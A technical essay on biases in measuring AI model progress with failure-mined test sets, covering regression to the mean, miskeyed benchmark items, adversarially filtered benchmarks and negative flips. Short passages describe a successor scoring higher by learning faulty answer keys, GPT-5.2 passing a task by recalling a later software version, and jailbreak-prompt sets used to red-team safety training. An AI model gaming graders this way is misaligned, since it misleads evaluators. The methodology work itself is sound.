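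*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to how Recht's team chose the photos. The team had shown each photo to about ten people and asked whether it matched its label. The share who said yes is the photo's selection frequency, and photos with a high frequency are easier for models too. To make the new test as hard as the old one, the team picked Flickr photos whose selection frequencies matched those of the ImageNet photos.

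Ten people's votes give only a rough estimate of how clear a photo is. The Flickr photos were a mix of clear and unclear ones, while ImageNet's creators had already filtered out most of the unclear photos from theirs. If a photo from each source got eight votes out of ten, the Flickr photo's score was more likely to be too high by chance. The new set therefore contained photos that were harder than their scores suggested.

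Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping coins. If you flip a large pile of fair coins ten times each and keep the few that land heads every time, those few have the same record as two-headed coins, and you have to flip them again to tell the difference.

The researchers did the equivalent by showing each photo to 40 new people. The new photos had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the old ones in the original measurements, 73% against 71%, but a lower one when remeasured, 80.7% against 85.2%. Adjusting for the new frequencies reduced the average gap in model accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from 40 people still contain some noise, and two statistical corrections for it reduced the gap further, to 4.6 and 3.6 points, the latter with a margin of error of 1.5 points.

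When Engstrom's team repeated the selection using five people's votes per photo instead of ten, the gap grew from 12 points to 14, as it should if noise caused it.

Recht's team chose photos partly because they had looked clear, so the photos looked less clear the second time. The bias has the opposite sign in a failure-mined set, where a developer chooses prompts because the model did badly on them and the model then does better the second time. In both cases, the result used to select an item is a biased estimate of its next result.

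### Accident black spots

Road engineers have known about this problem since at least the 1980s. Authorities usually choose sites for safety work because many accidents have happened there. The US Federal Highway Administration explains that accidents at such a site would probably fall in the next period even without the work, so a simple before-and-after comparison tends to exaggerate the work's benefit.

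The size of the effect is usually hard to measure because work begins soon after the authorities choose the sites. But in Flanders, Belgium, the government picked out dangerous junctions, known as black spots, from their accident records for 1997 to 1999, and rebuilding didn't start until 2003. De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues, in *The Magnitude of the Regression to the Mean Effect in Traffic Crashes*, used the years in between to see what happened without any treatment.

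At 143 junctions in Flanders with several severe crashes, such crashes fell by 36%. Part of this reflected a general decline across the region, but a fall of 21% remained after allowing for that trend, although nobody had changed the junctions. Injury crashes of all kinds, which are more common, fell by 13% at 169 junctions, or by 5% after allowing for the trend. The larger fall in severe crashes fits regression to the mean, since chance has more influence on small counts. It also suggests that developers should be most careful with rare and serious failures.

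The standard remedy is the empirical Bayes method, which Hauer, Harwood and colleagues, in *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method*, set out in a tutorial. It combines a site's own record with the average for similar sites:

expected accidents = w × (average for similar sites) + (1 − w) × (accidents at this site)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the site's record is short or when similar sites differ little. Suppose similar junctions average 2 severe crashes in three years, this one had 6, and w is 0.6. The expected number for the next three years is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6. If the authority rebuilds the junction and 3 crashes follow, the work has prevented about 17% of the expected crashes. Simply comparing 3 with the earlier 6 would give a reduction of 50%.

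With this correction, De Pauw and colleagues found no significant change in severe crashes. Their best estimate was an 11% rise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5% fall to a 30% rise. This result is not fully independent, because they calculated the average for similar sites from black-spot crashes in 2000 to 2003, which overlaps with the years they were testing. The 21% fall at untreated junctions is better evidence.

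Correcting for regression to the mean can change how effective a policy appears. An evaluation of British speed cameras found that fatal and serious collisions fell by 50% at a subset of sites. After the correction, the cameras' estimated effect was 20%, according to TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards in casualty data*, which cautions that the subset was small and perhaps unrepresentative.

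The same formula works for prompts. If failure probabilities follow a Beta(a, b) distribution and the developer has run a prompt n times, then w = (a + b) ÷ (a + b + n). For the concentrated model after one failure, w is 1/2, and the expected failure rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 100% = 55%. For the scattered model, w is 10/11 and the expected failure rate is 18%. These rates match the earlier figures, in which 45% and 82% of the saved prompts would pass. But to use the formula, the developer has to know how failure probabilities vary across all prompts, which they can't learn from one run of each prompt.

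### Rerunning the predecessor

De Pauw and colleagues mention a simpler remedy, which Maher and Mountain proposed in 2009. The authority chooses its sites, waits a few years, and uses the accidents during the wait as the "before" figure. Because the sites were chosen before those accidents happened, the selection does not bias the figure. The drawback is that dangerous junctions go untreated during the wait.

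AI developers can get the same kind of baseline without the wait, by running the predecessor again. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Run the predecessor several times on every prompt in the failure-mined set, generating fresh replies.
2. Run the successor the same number of times, with the same tools and instructions.
3. Mark all the replies with the same grader.
4. Compare the two pass rates, leaving out the predecessor's original failures.

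Averaging the original failure into the baseline makes the successor look better than it should. If the concentrated model passes 45% of four fresh runs per prompt, counting the original failure as a fifth run lowers the baseline to 36%. A similar mistake is to count a prompt as fixed if any of several runs passes. On a set of 500 programming tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the agent DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% on one attempt and 52.9% when one success in five attempts was enough. So after failing a task once, the agent would pass at least one of four more attempts about 28% of the time.

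A developer can state the result as the share of the predecessor's repeatable failures that the successor has removed:

(F − same-model fix rate) ÷ (1 − same-model fix rate)

With a fix rate of 80% and a same-model fix rate of 45%, the failure rate on the set falls from 55% to 20%, a reduction of 35 ÷ 55, or about 64%. With a same-model fix rate of 82%, the failure rate rises from 18% to 20%, so the reduction is negative.

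Several runs per prompt make the baseline much more precise. For a set of 50 prompts from the concentrated model, the same-model fix rate would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points with a single rerun and under 3 with five. Small improvements take far more runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, on their 500 tasks, a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs per agent and a gain of 1 point takes 36. Most developers will be looking for larger differences on a failure-mined set, so five runs are a reasonable start. They should also report the baseline separately for each kind of failure, because crashes disappear much more often than analytical mistakes do.

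The developer has to do this while it can still run the old model with its original tools. The safest time is when it first saves the failure. If the old model is no longer available, the next best option is an empirical Bayes estimate from earlier repeated runs.

Rerunning the old model on the same prompts removes the advantage its successor gets from random variation in answers or grading. It doesn't correct an answer key that is consistently wrong, and it doesn't remove lasting differences between the models. The old model may be consistently weak on these prompts, while the successor is weak on others.

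## Wrong answer keys and disputed labels among recorded failures

Rerunning the earlier model cannot expose a wrong answer key. If the key to a chemistry question is wrong, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong on every run, and the developer will record a consistent failure. Ambiguous questions and graders that reject correct answers have the same effect. Bad items of all three kinds are much more common in a set built from failures than in the test it came from, because a good model fails nearly all the bad items and very few of the sound ones.

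### How selection concentrates bad items

Suppose 3% of the answer keys in a 1,000-question test are wrong, and a model errs on 5% of the questions with correct keys. The model answers the 30 miskeyed questions correctly but is marked wrong on them, and it gets about 48 of the other 970 wrong. The miskeyed questions are 3% of the test but about 38% of the recorded failures, so a perfect successor would have a fix rate of only 62%.

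If b is the share of bad items in the test and e is the model's error rate on the sound ones, then

share of bad items among failures = b ÷ (b + (1 − b) × e)

The formula assumes that the model fails every bad item. That slightly overstates the problem, since a model's mistake will occasionally match a wrong key. With b at 3%, the share depends heavily on how good the predecessor is:

| Predecessor's error rate on sound items | Recorded failures per 1,000 | Share that are bad items | Fix rate of a perfect successor |
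|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 224 | 13% | 87% |
| 10% | 127 | 24% | 76% |
| 5% | 79 | 38% | 62% |
| 1% | 40 | 76% | 24% |

A developer that builds a new set from each generation's failures could therefore mistake a falling fix rate for slowing progress, when the rate is falling because each set contains a larger share of bad items.

Saving only repeated failures reduces regression to the mean but makes this problem worse. If half of the real failures in the 5% example recur on a second run, the developer keeps about 24 of them and all 30 bad items, so the share of bad items rises from 38% to 55%.

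A successor can also score higher than a perfect model by learning the faulty keys. If it learned all 30 but fixed only half of the real failures, its fix rate would be 69%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in many academic subjects, each kept only if leading models failed it. A question with a wrong answer key easily passes that filter. The human review that followed was not designed to catch every such question, because reviewers did not have to fully verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

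In 2025 FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the lab found wrong or misleading answers to about 29% of them. The exam's creators, Phan and colleagues, then rechecked the biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated expert disagreement at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough. Their estimate for the whole exam was 15.4%. The true error rate in those subjects is uncertain, but even the lowest estimate is far above the 3% in the example.

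Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did the most thorough recheck, *HLE-Verified*. They confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. On text questions where they changed the question or the answer, models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. Most models' gains on the whole text set were about a quarter as large, which implies that roughly a quarter of the text questions had a flaw that affected scoring.

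All seven models in the comparison scored higher on the repaired questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. One possible explanation is that many of these questions had entered the exam because their keys were wrong, not because they were hard. The repair teams also looked at several models' answers while working out the new keys, which may have raised scores by biasing some keys toward answers that models tend to give.

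### Coding tasks that models kept failing

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. The set was supposed to be free of faulty tasks, because OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidates in 2024 before choosing the 500.

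OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they found. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so many correct solutions crash.
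- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single bug, but the tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

These percentages amount to 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full set. If the 362 tasks outside the audit have no such flaws, selecting the tasks o3 struggled with raised the flawed share from 16% to 59%. A developer that used the 138 audited tasks to test o3's successor could expect it to solve little more than the 56 sound tasks, or 41%, unless it had inside knowledge.

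GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. It passed because of this recall, which isn't the skill the task was meant to measure. By comparison, the best published score on this benchmark had risen by only 30 tasks, or six percentage points, in the previous six months.

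### Policy labels

Safety tests have no conventional answer key, but the labels for whether a reply breaks the rules can also be wrong. On the "hate" category of the Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.943 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.868, so the failure rate had apparently more than doubled, from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Translating such text does not violate its policies.

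If a developer saved these translations as failures, the next model could "fix" them by refusing to translate hateful text. Its fix rate would rise, but it would become less useful to historians and content moderators.

A surprisingly low score is more likely to prompt an investigation than a surprisingly high one, but even low scores don't always get a published explanation. GPT-5.5's score for extremism fell by the same 7.5 points, from 1.000 to 0.925, and OpenAI gives no specific cause.

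### Cases on which people disagree

Some labels are disputed rather than wrong. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied the effect of making a test harder by removing the examples that are easy for a chosen model, called the adversary. The filtering method trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the examples and drops the examples that they usually get right. Phang's team repeated this with 18 adversaries.

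Two of their datasets ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five people had labeled each example, and the official answer needed the agreement of only three. The stronger the adversary, the less these people had agreed on the examples that survived the filter, but agreement was consistently high on the examples that the filter dropped in its first round. The filter also changed how the models ranked.

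Low agreement can mean that an example is hard, ambiguous or mislabeled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which. Later audits help because experts examined each item. They found that many of the items that models failed in the coding and science benchmarks were defective. Even so, Zhai and colleagues could not decide on 28% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

For disputed cases, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers are distributed. A developer without the budget for this could at least report the fix rate with and without the disputed cases. If a successor fixes 80% of the sound cases but only 30% of the disputed ones, the lower rate is probably due more to the labels than to the model.

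### Why reviewing only the remaining failures is biased

A developer can clean a failure-mined set by having experts review it. To save time, the developer may ask them to review only the cases the successor still fails. The experts then catch the labeling errors that count against the successor but miss those that count in its favor.

Say the successor passes 400 of 500 saved cases, and the grader has wrongly failed 20 replies and wrongly passed 20 others. The errors cancel out, so the fix rate of 80% is correct. If experts review only the 100 failures and correct the 20 mistakes there, the measured fix rate rises to 84%, which is too high.

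Undeserved passes are common enough to matter. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

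In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine six benchmarks. On four of them, to save work, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Across three of those four, 148 of the 152 failures reviewed were due to flaws in the question, the key or the grader, and the other four were the model's mistakes. One grader gave zero credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent expression √6P/18.

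I find those 148 cases convincing evidence that the benchmarks were flawed, but the corrected ranking of models is less reliable. Before the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score on two of the four benchmarks. Afterward it led on all four, moving from last to first on one. A review that looked only at GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would tend to produce this result. The change doesn't prove bias, because Ansari and colleagues also regraded all the models with a common grader, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have lost more points than the other models under the old graders.

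Selecting cases that any of several models failed is fairer. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) did this for samples from fifteen older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They describe their error count as a lower bound, since every model might read an ambiguous question the way the key does and so pass it. On most of the benchmarks, bad items accounted for more than half of the models' failures.

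The remaining failures were real errors, and some were surprisingly basic. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks what "it" refers to. Most of the models answered the pen instead of the coffee. A developer who dismissed the remaining failures as noise would have missed this error.

To avoid the bias, reviewers should check passes as well as failures, without knowing which model wrote a reply or how the grader marked it. Judging the question and the key before seeing any reply also helps, because a persuasive wrong answer can't sway them. The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro followed roughly this order, forming a view from the task, its tests and the reference solution before consulting the models' attempts. But they reviewed only the 286 of 731 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, and the filter had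 used the models' attempts to choose them. If reviewers reject an item, the developer should remove it from both models' results.

Reviewing every pass can be expensive, but the developer can review a random sample instead. In the example with 400 passes, experts could check 100 of them. If they found 5 undeserved passes, the developer would estimate 20 in total and subtract them. The estimate would be rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 45, so a developer that wants to claim a small improvement would need to check more passes.

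## Test sets aimed at one model

Two models that are equally good overall can each look much better than the other on a test made from the other's failures. Rerunning the old model does not correct this bias, because it comes from lasting differences between the models, not from chance.

Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of the same 1,000 prompts, and they have 50 failures in common. Each model fails the same prompts on every run, and every answer key is correct.

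| Test set | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 prompts | 100 | 100 |
| A's 100 failures | 100 | 50 |
| B's 100 failures | 50 | 100 |

If the developer collects A's failures and tests B on them, B's fix rate is 50%, although B fails as often as A. If the developer collects B's failures instead, A's fix rate is 50%. A's same-model fix rate is zero, so correcting for it changes nothing. B passes 50 of the prompts that A fails, but the set built from A's failures omits another 50 prompts that only B fails.

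### How the fix rate depends on overlap

If the successor also fails a share o of the predecessor's failures, then F = 1 − o. The true reduction in failures is 1 − e_new ÷ e_old, and the fix rate exceeds it by

(share of all prompts that only the successor fails) ÷ e_old

In the example this is 5% ÷ 10%, or 50 percentage points. If two models each fail 10% of prompts, the fix rate can be anything from 0%, if they fail the same prompts, to 100%, if they share no failures. If their failures were independent, the second model would fail about 10 of every 100 prompts the first model failed, and the fix rate would be 90%.

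The bias favors successors that are unlike the predecessor. Suppose model C is an updated version of A that fixes 40 of A's failures and adds no new ones. C fails only 60 of the 1,000 prompts, the fewest of the three models, but its fix rate is 40%, compared with 50% for B. A developer using fix rates to choose between an update of its own model and another company's model could easily pick the worse one.

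### Benchmarks built against a current model

AI researchers have much experience with this problem because they have often made tests harder by searching for items that a current model, called the adversary, fails. If they repeat the search as models improve, the result is a dynamic benchmark.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built an image test called ImageNet-A this way in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They downloaded photographs of 200 kinds of object and deleted those that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, could recognize. Of 81,413 dragonfly photos, 8,925 remained, and the team picked 80 by hand. The full set has 7,500 images. Ordinary classifiers recognize at least 90% of normal photos of the same objects, but a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored about 2%. ResNet-152, a larger model of the same design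 as ResNet-50, scored 6.1%, and the best model of a newer type scored 28.2%.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) plotted many models' scores on ImageNet-A against their scores on ordinary photos and found a "knee" at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the model used to filter the test set. Models weaker than ResNet-50 all do about equally badly on ImageNet-A, and scores climb steeply among stronger models. The filter produced this pattern, so someone who looked only at ImageNet-A would wrongly conclude that image recognition had improved suddenly just after ResNet-50.

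In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues had people write the test items. A model had to judge whether a statement was true, false or neither, given a short passage, and the writers tried to produce statements it would misjudge. Other people then checked the labels, and the test sets contain only the model errors they confirmed. The target was Google's language model BERT in the first of three rounds and versions of RoBERTa, a stronger model, in the other two.

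The table compares the two models after training on the same ordinary data. MNLI is an older test that nobody aimed at either model.

| | MNLI | Round 1 (aimed at BERT) | Round 2 (aimed at RoBERTa) | Round 3 (aimed at RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa makes about 31% fewer errors than BERT on MNLI. It fixes 47.6% of BERT's failures, but a model guessing at random would appear to fix 33%. In the later rounds, RoBERTa does worse than BERT. The adversaries, which were RoBERTa models with extra training, scored even lower, at 19% and 20%.

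Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, came closest to the example of A and B. They collected three sets of reading questions, now called AdversarialQA, from the failures of BERT, RoBERTa and an older model, BiDAF. They then trained fresh copies of the models on ordinary questions plus separate training questions from all three sets. On the test questions aimed at BERT, RoBERTa gave the exact answer 55.1% of the time and BERT 52.1%. On those aimed at RoBERTa, BERT scored 43.0% and RoBERTa 41.6%. The second gap is small, given that scores varied by about a point between training runs, but the models' ranking also reversed between the two test sets when they had trained only on ordinary questions.

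Some of the failures were specific to one training run. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each adversary on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The retrained models answered 12% to 19% of the questions their originals had failed exactly right, while the originals still scored zero. A developer could therefore report a fix rate of up to 19% on these test sets just by retraining its model, and testing the predecessor again would not reveal this. The equivalent figure for ImageNet-A was only 2.2%, probably because its filter was stricter. It removed an image if either of two ResNet-50s recognized any of ten crops or gave the right answer more than 15% confidence.

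In 2021 a team including Bartolo, Nie and Williams introduced Dynabench, which Phang and colleagues describe as a platform for continuously collecting data this way.

### TruthfulQA's two halves

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Only some of its 817 questions were filtered using a model's answers, which allows an unusually direct check for selection effects. The team first wrote questions and discarded those that the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) consistently answered correctly, leaving 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them on the model.

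Truth scores range from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues published scores for all the questions and for the unfiltered ones, and the filtered scores below are derived from those two sets.

| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (adversary) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

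The adversary scores half as high on the filtered questions as on the unfiltered ones, while the other two models score only about 0.04 or 0.05 lower. The largest GPT-3 is slightly more truthful than the 6.7-billion-parameter version on the unfiltered questions but less truthful on the full test.

The best-known result from *TruthfulQA* was that larger models were generally less truthful. This result depends only partly on the filter. The largest model was also the least truthful in the GPT-J family, which the filter did not target. But among the GPT-3 models, the final drop in truthfulness, from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters, appears only when the filtered questions are included.

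The check is hard to repeat because the GPT-3 model that did the filtering is no longer available. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), which built a new version of TruthfulQA to see whether models had learned the published questions, could therefore recreate only the unfiltered part.

### Eighteen adversaries on the same questions

These benchmarks each used only a few adversary models, so it is hard to separate the adversary's effect from that of the test's other features. Phang and colleagues solved this by filtering the same four datasets with 18 adversary models, then testing all 18 on every filtered set.

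In each round, the AFLite filter trains 64 simple classifiers on the adversary's representations of the examples and removes every test example that at least 75% of the classifiers get right. It stops when a round removes few examples.

The filter made the tests harder. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary had filtered it. Stronger adversaries generally produced tests that were harder for all the models, which is what a benchmark designer would want.

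The models' rankings changed from one adversary to the next, even when Phang and colleagues ignored the cases in which a model was tested on examples it had been used to filter. On the two datasets of commonsense questions, the stronger models tended to stay near the top. On the other two datasets, including MNLI, the order changed substantially when the adversary was strong.

Part of this may be noise. Once all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a handful of answers can move a model several places in the ranking. But noise should move some models up and others down. When the test set was filtered using the model being ranked, that model usually fell several places, and none rose. The only models that didn't fall were among the weakest, which had little or no room to fall.

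The model under test and the adversary were trained separately from the same pretrained base, the general-purpose model from which developers train more specialized versions. A successor built on its predecessor's base may therefore inherit part of the penalty, as model C did in the example.

Test composition can also change rankings when no one is targeting a particular model. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew 1,000-question tests from the same large pool in four ways and found that the choice of method could change which of two models scored higher. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky and Gureeva, 2025) showed that small edits to existing questions can lower one model's score with little effect on other models' scores.

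### What happens after many rounds

A developer might hope that the bias will wash out if it keeps collecting failures from each new model. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied a simplified version of this process mathematically. In each round:

1. Model builders train a classifier that is wrong on at most a share ε of the current data.
2. People find the cases that this classifier gets wrong, out of all the cases that matter.
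3. The next dataset mixes the original data with the failures from every round so far, in equal parts.

At the end, the classifiers vote on each case and the majority wins.

Three rounds greatly reduce the limit on error. Suppose ε is 1% and the original data match the cases that matter. The first classifier is wrong on at most 1% of cases. Those failures make up half of the second dataset, so the second classifier can repeat at most 2% of them without exceeding its limit of 1% on that dataset. The first two classifiers are therefore both wrong on at most 0.02% of cases. The same reasoning gives limits of 0.03% and 0.06% for the other two pairs. The majority vote is wrong only when at least two classifiers are, so it fails on at most 0.11% of cases, the sum of the three limits, compared with 1% for a single classifier. In general, the limit after three rounds is proportional to ε².

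Further rounds may not help. Shirali and colleagues prove that in the worst case the error can stay at ε²/8 or more, however many rounds there are. The main reason is forgetting, as each round's failures become a smaller part of the mixture when new ones arrive. Once the mixture has 20 equal parts, a classifier that is wrong on 5% of the data could fail every case in one part. That part could be the original data, so a score of 95% on a large collection of old failures and ordinary cases guarantees very little about the ordinary cases.

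The researchers also simulated the process on a set of small images and a set of sentence pairs. They kept only examples that an existing model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. In 100 simulated sequences on the images and 50 on the sentence pairs, the average error leveled off above zero.

Feeding three separate votes into a final vote lowers the limit to the order of ε³, but it takes nine rounds of searching for failures instead of three. If some labels are random, the mixture can fill up with mislabeled cases, much as failure-mined sets do.

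The lower limit is a worst case, and results may be better in practice. Phang and colleagues cite research by Wallace and others in which models trained on many successive rounds of this data performed better. However, the positive result applies to a vote among all the models, whereas developers usually replace the old model with the new one.

### OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts

The same bias affects safety tests of current models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. Other models had been instructed to write prompts that would get past the safety training of earlier GPT models. The score is the share of prompts on which the tested model refuses to give unsafe help.

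GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra. OpenAI says this is expected because the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models, and adds that the earlier models' scores do not represent real use. The same caution applies to the size of Astra's lead. Astra would probably have scored higher than its predecessors on these prompts even if it were no more robust overall, just as B did better than A on A's failures. The 95% confidence intervals that OpenAI reports do not account for this bias, and adding more prompts would narrow the intervals without reducing the bias.

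Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which helps show that Astra learned more than how to recognize one attacker's prompts. The comparison with Sol is still unfair, because OpenAI describes the whole set as aimed at earlier models.

A second test is fairer because the attackers adjust their approach based on the tested model's answers, so every model faces attempts aimed at it. Astra improved on its predecessors there too, which is better evidence of a real gain than its result on the fixed set. Astra could still have some advantage if the attackers learned their methods mainly from older models.

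OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes testing Astra on jailbreaks found in earlier periods and then running new rounds with OpenAI's latest attackers. The old jailbreaks show whether known vulnerabilities remain, and the new rounds are meant to find vulnerabilities that only Astra has.

### Why researchers still build such tests

Adversarial sets can find weaknesses that saturated tests miss, and the failures are often real and shared by many models. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people can recognize about 90% of the ImageNet-A images. They found that many of the classifiers' mistakes came from relying on the background, such as treating a hummingbird feeder as a hummingbird. Models with quite different designs made errors on the same images.

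Lin and colleagues tested whether models failed because the questions were confusingly worded. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the largest models did well on the new versions. This is good evidence that the misconceptions caused most of the failures, regardless of how the filter affected the rankings.

Nie and colleagues add that a benchmark of this kind need not become obsolete, because people can always collect another round against a newer model. Old rounds do become less challenging as models improve. By 2020, RoBERTa answered about 60% of the questions aimed at BiDAF exactly right, close to the 63% that a person managed.

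All of this supports using such sets to learn what models get wrong, but it gives weaker support for using them to compare the adversary with other models. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and advise against judging a set's difficulty by the adversary's own score.

### Mining from several models

One remedy is to collect failures from more than one model. In the first example, A and B fail 150 different prompts between them. On a set of all 150, each model fails 100, so the set correctly shows a tie.

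The remedy works only for models whose failures went into the set. Suppose a third model, D, also fails 100 of the 1,000 prompts: the 50 that A and B both fail, and 50 that neither of them fails. On the set of 150, A and B each fail 67% and D fails 33%. D appears to fail half as often as the others, although all three fail equally often on the full 1,000 prompts. A successor is usually in D's position, because the developer built the set before the successor existed. Adding failures from more old models does not change that, so a fair comparison also requires looking for the successor's own failures.

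The contributing models also need to differ from one another. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, the RoBERTa adversaries were groups of models trained with different random seeds. This kept the writers from exploiting the quirks of a single copy, but BERT still beat RoBERTa on the examples they wrote.

Taking the same number of failures from each model introduces another error. Suppose A fails 200 of 1,000 prompts and B fails 100, including 50 that A also fails. The developer draws 100 failures at random from A's list and takes all 100 of B's. A will fail about 150 of these 200 cases and B about 125, so A appears to fail only 20% more often than B when it fails twice as often on the original prompts. To avoid this, the developer has to know how often each model fails on those prompts.

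Running several models costs more, and it doesn't remove examples on which people disagree. Phang and colleagues found such examples in the filtered sets of every strong adversary. But developers can check for bias toward or against the models they used. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, used models from five families to filter its data. It then compared each family's average safety score with that of three models from outside those families, to look for an unfair advantage. Developers of a set that keeps only failures would need to check for an unfair penalty instead.

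## Failures the new model introduces

An evaluation set built from one earlier model's failures contains no cases that the earlier model passed. The new model could fail any number of such cases without changing its fix rate. Rerunning the earlier model, correcting the labels or collecting more of its failures does not fill this gap, because none of these steps adds cases it passed.

Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong a negative flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate (NFR) as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all cases. The new-failure rate, R, divides the same flips by the predecessor's passes only, so

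NFR = (1 − e_old) × R

In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, the 475 new failures give an NFR of 4.75% and an R of 5%. The two rates are close when the predecessor rarely fails, but if it fails half the time, R is twice the NFR. Researchers use the name "negative flip rate" for both, so published rates need to be read with their definitions. For example, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as R.

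The definition by Yan's team has a practical advantage. Anyone who knows it and both models' error rates can work out the fix rate:

F = (e_old − e_new + NFR) ÷ e_old

### Image classifiers and language parsers

Yan's team measured negative flips in programs that recognize objects in photos. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) does the same for parsers, which turn a sentence into a structure that a computer can act on. The table gives the error rates from both papers and the values of F and R calculated from them.

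| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Fix rate | New-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained again | 30.2% | 30.3% | 21% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 | 30.2% | 25.9% | 31% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 30.2% | 22.9% | 38% | 5.8% |
| Image classifier, twice as many training photos | 28.6% | 23.7% | 31% | 5.6% |
| Image classifier, 500 categories to 1,000 | 19.3% | 23.7% | 19% | 10.0% |
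| Parser for spoken commands, larger base model | 14.3% | 13.0% | 32% | 3.9% |

For the first row, Yan's team trained the same classifier a second time. The second copy was no more accurate, but it fixed 21% of the first copy's errors and made about as many new ones.

The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate overall. It fixed the earlier model's errors on 9.3% of all the test photos but made new errors on 4.9%, for a net gain of 4.4 percentage points. A developer that tested it only on the old failures would miss the new errors and think the improvement was more than twice as large as it was.

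The results in the row for added categories are worse. Yan's team tested both classifiers only on photos from the original 500 categories, and the new classifier made more mistakes on them because it had also learned 500 others. Its fix rate was still 19%.

Successive models do share many strengths. The retrained ResNet-18 failed on 9.2% of the photos that the first copy got right, compared with 30.3% of all photos. If the two copies' errors had been independent, both figures would be about 30%.

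Cai and colleagues also calculated what share of the new model's errors were ones the old model had not made. The share reached 29% when they replaced the parser's base model with a larger one and counted individual parts of each command. They give the example of a virtual assistant that no longer understands a user's favorite way of asking about traffic, which would probably bother that user even if the average score had risen.

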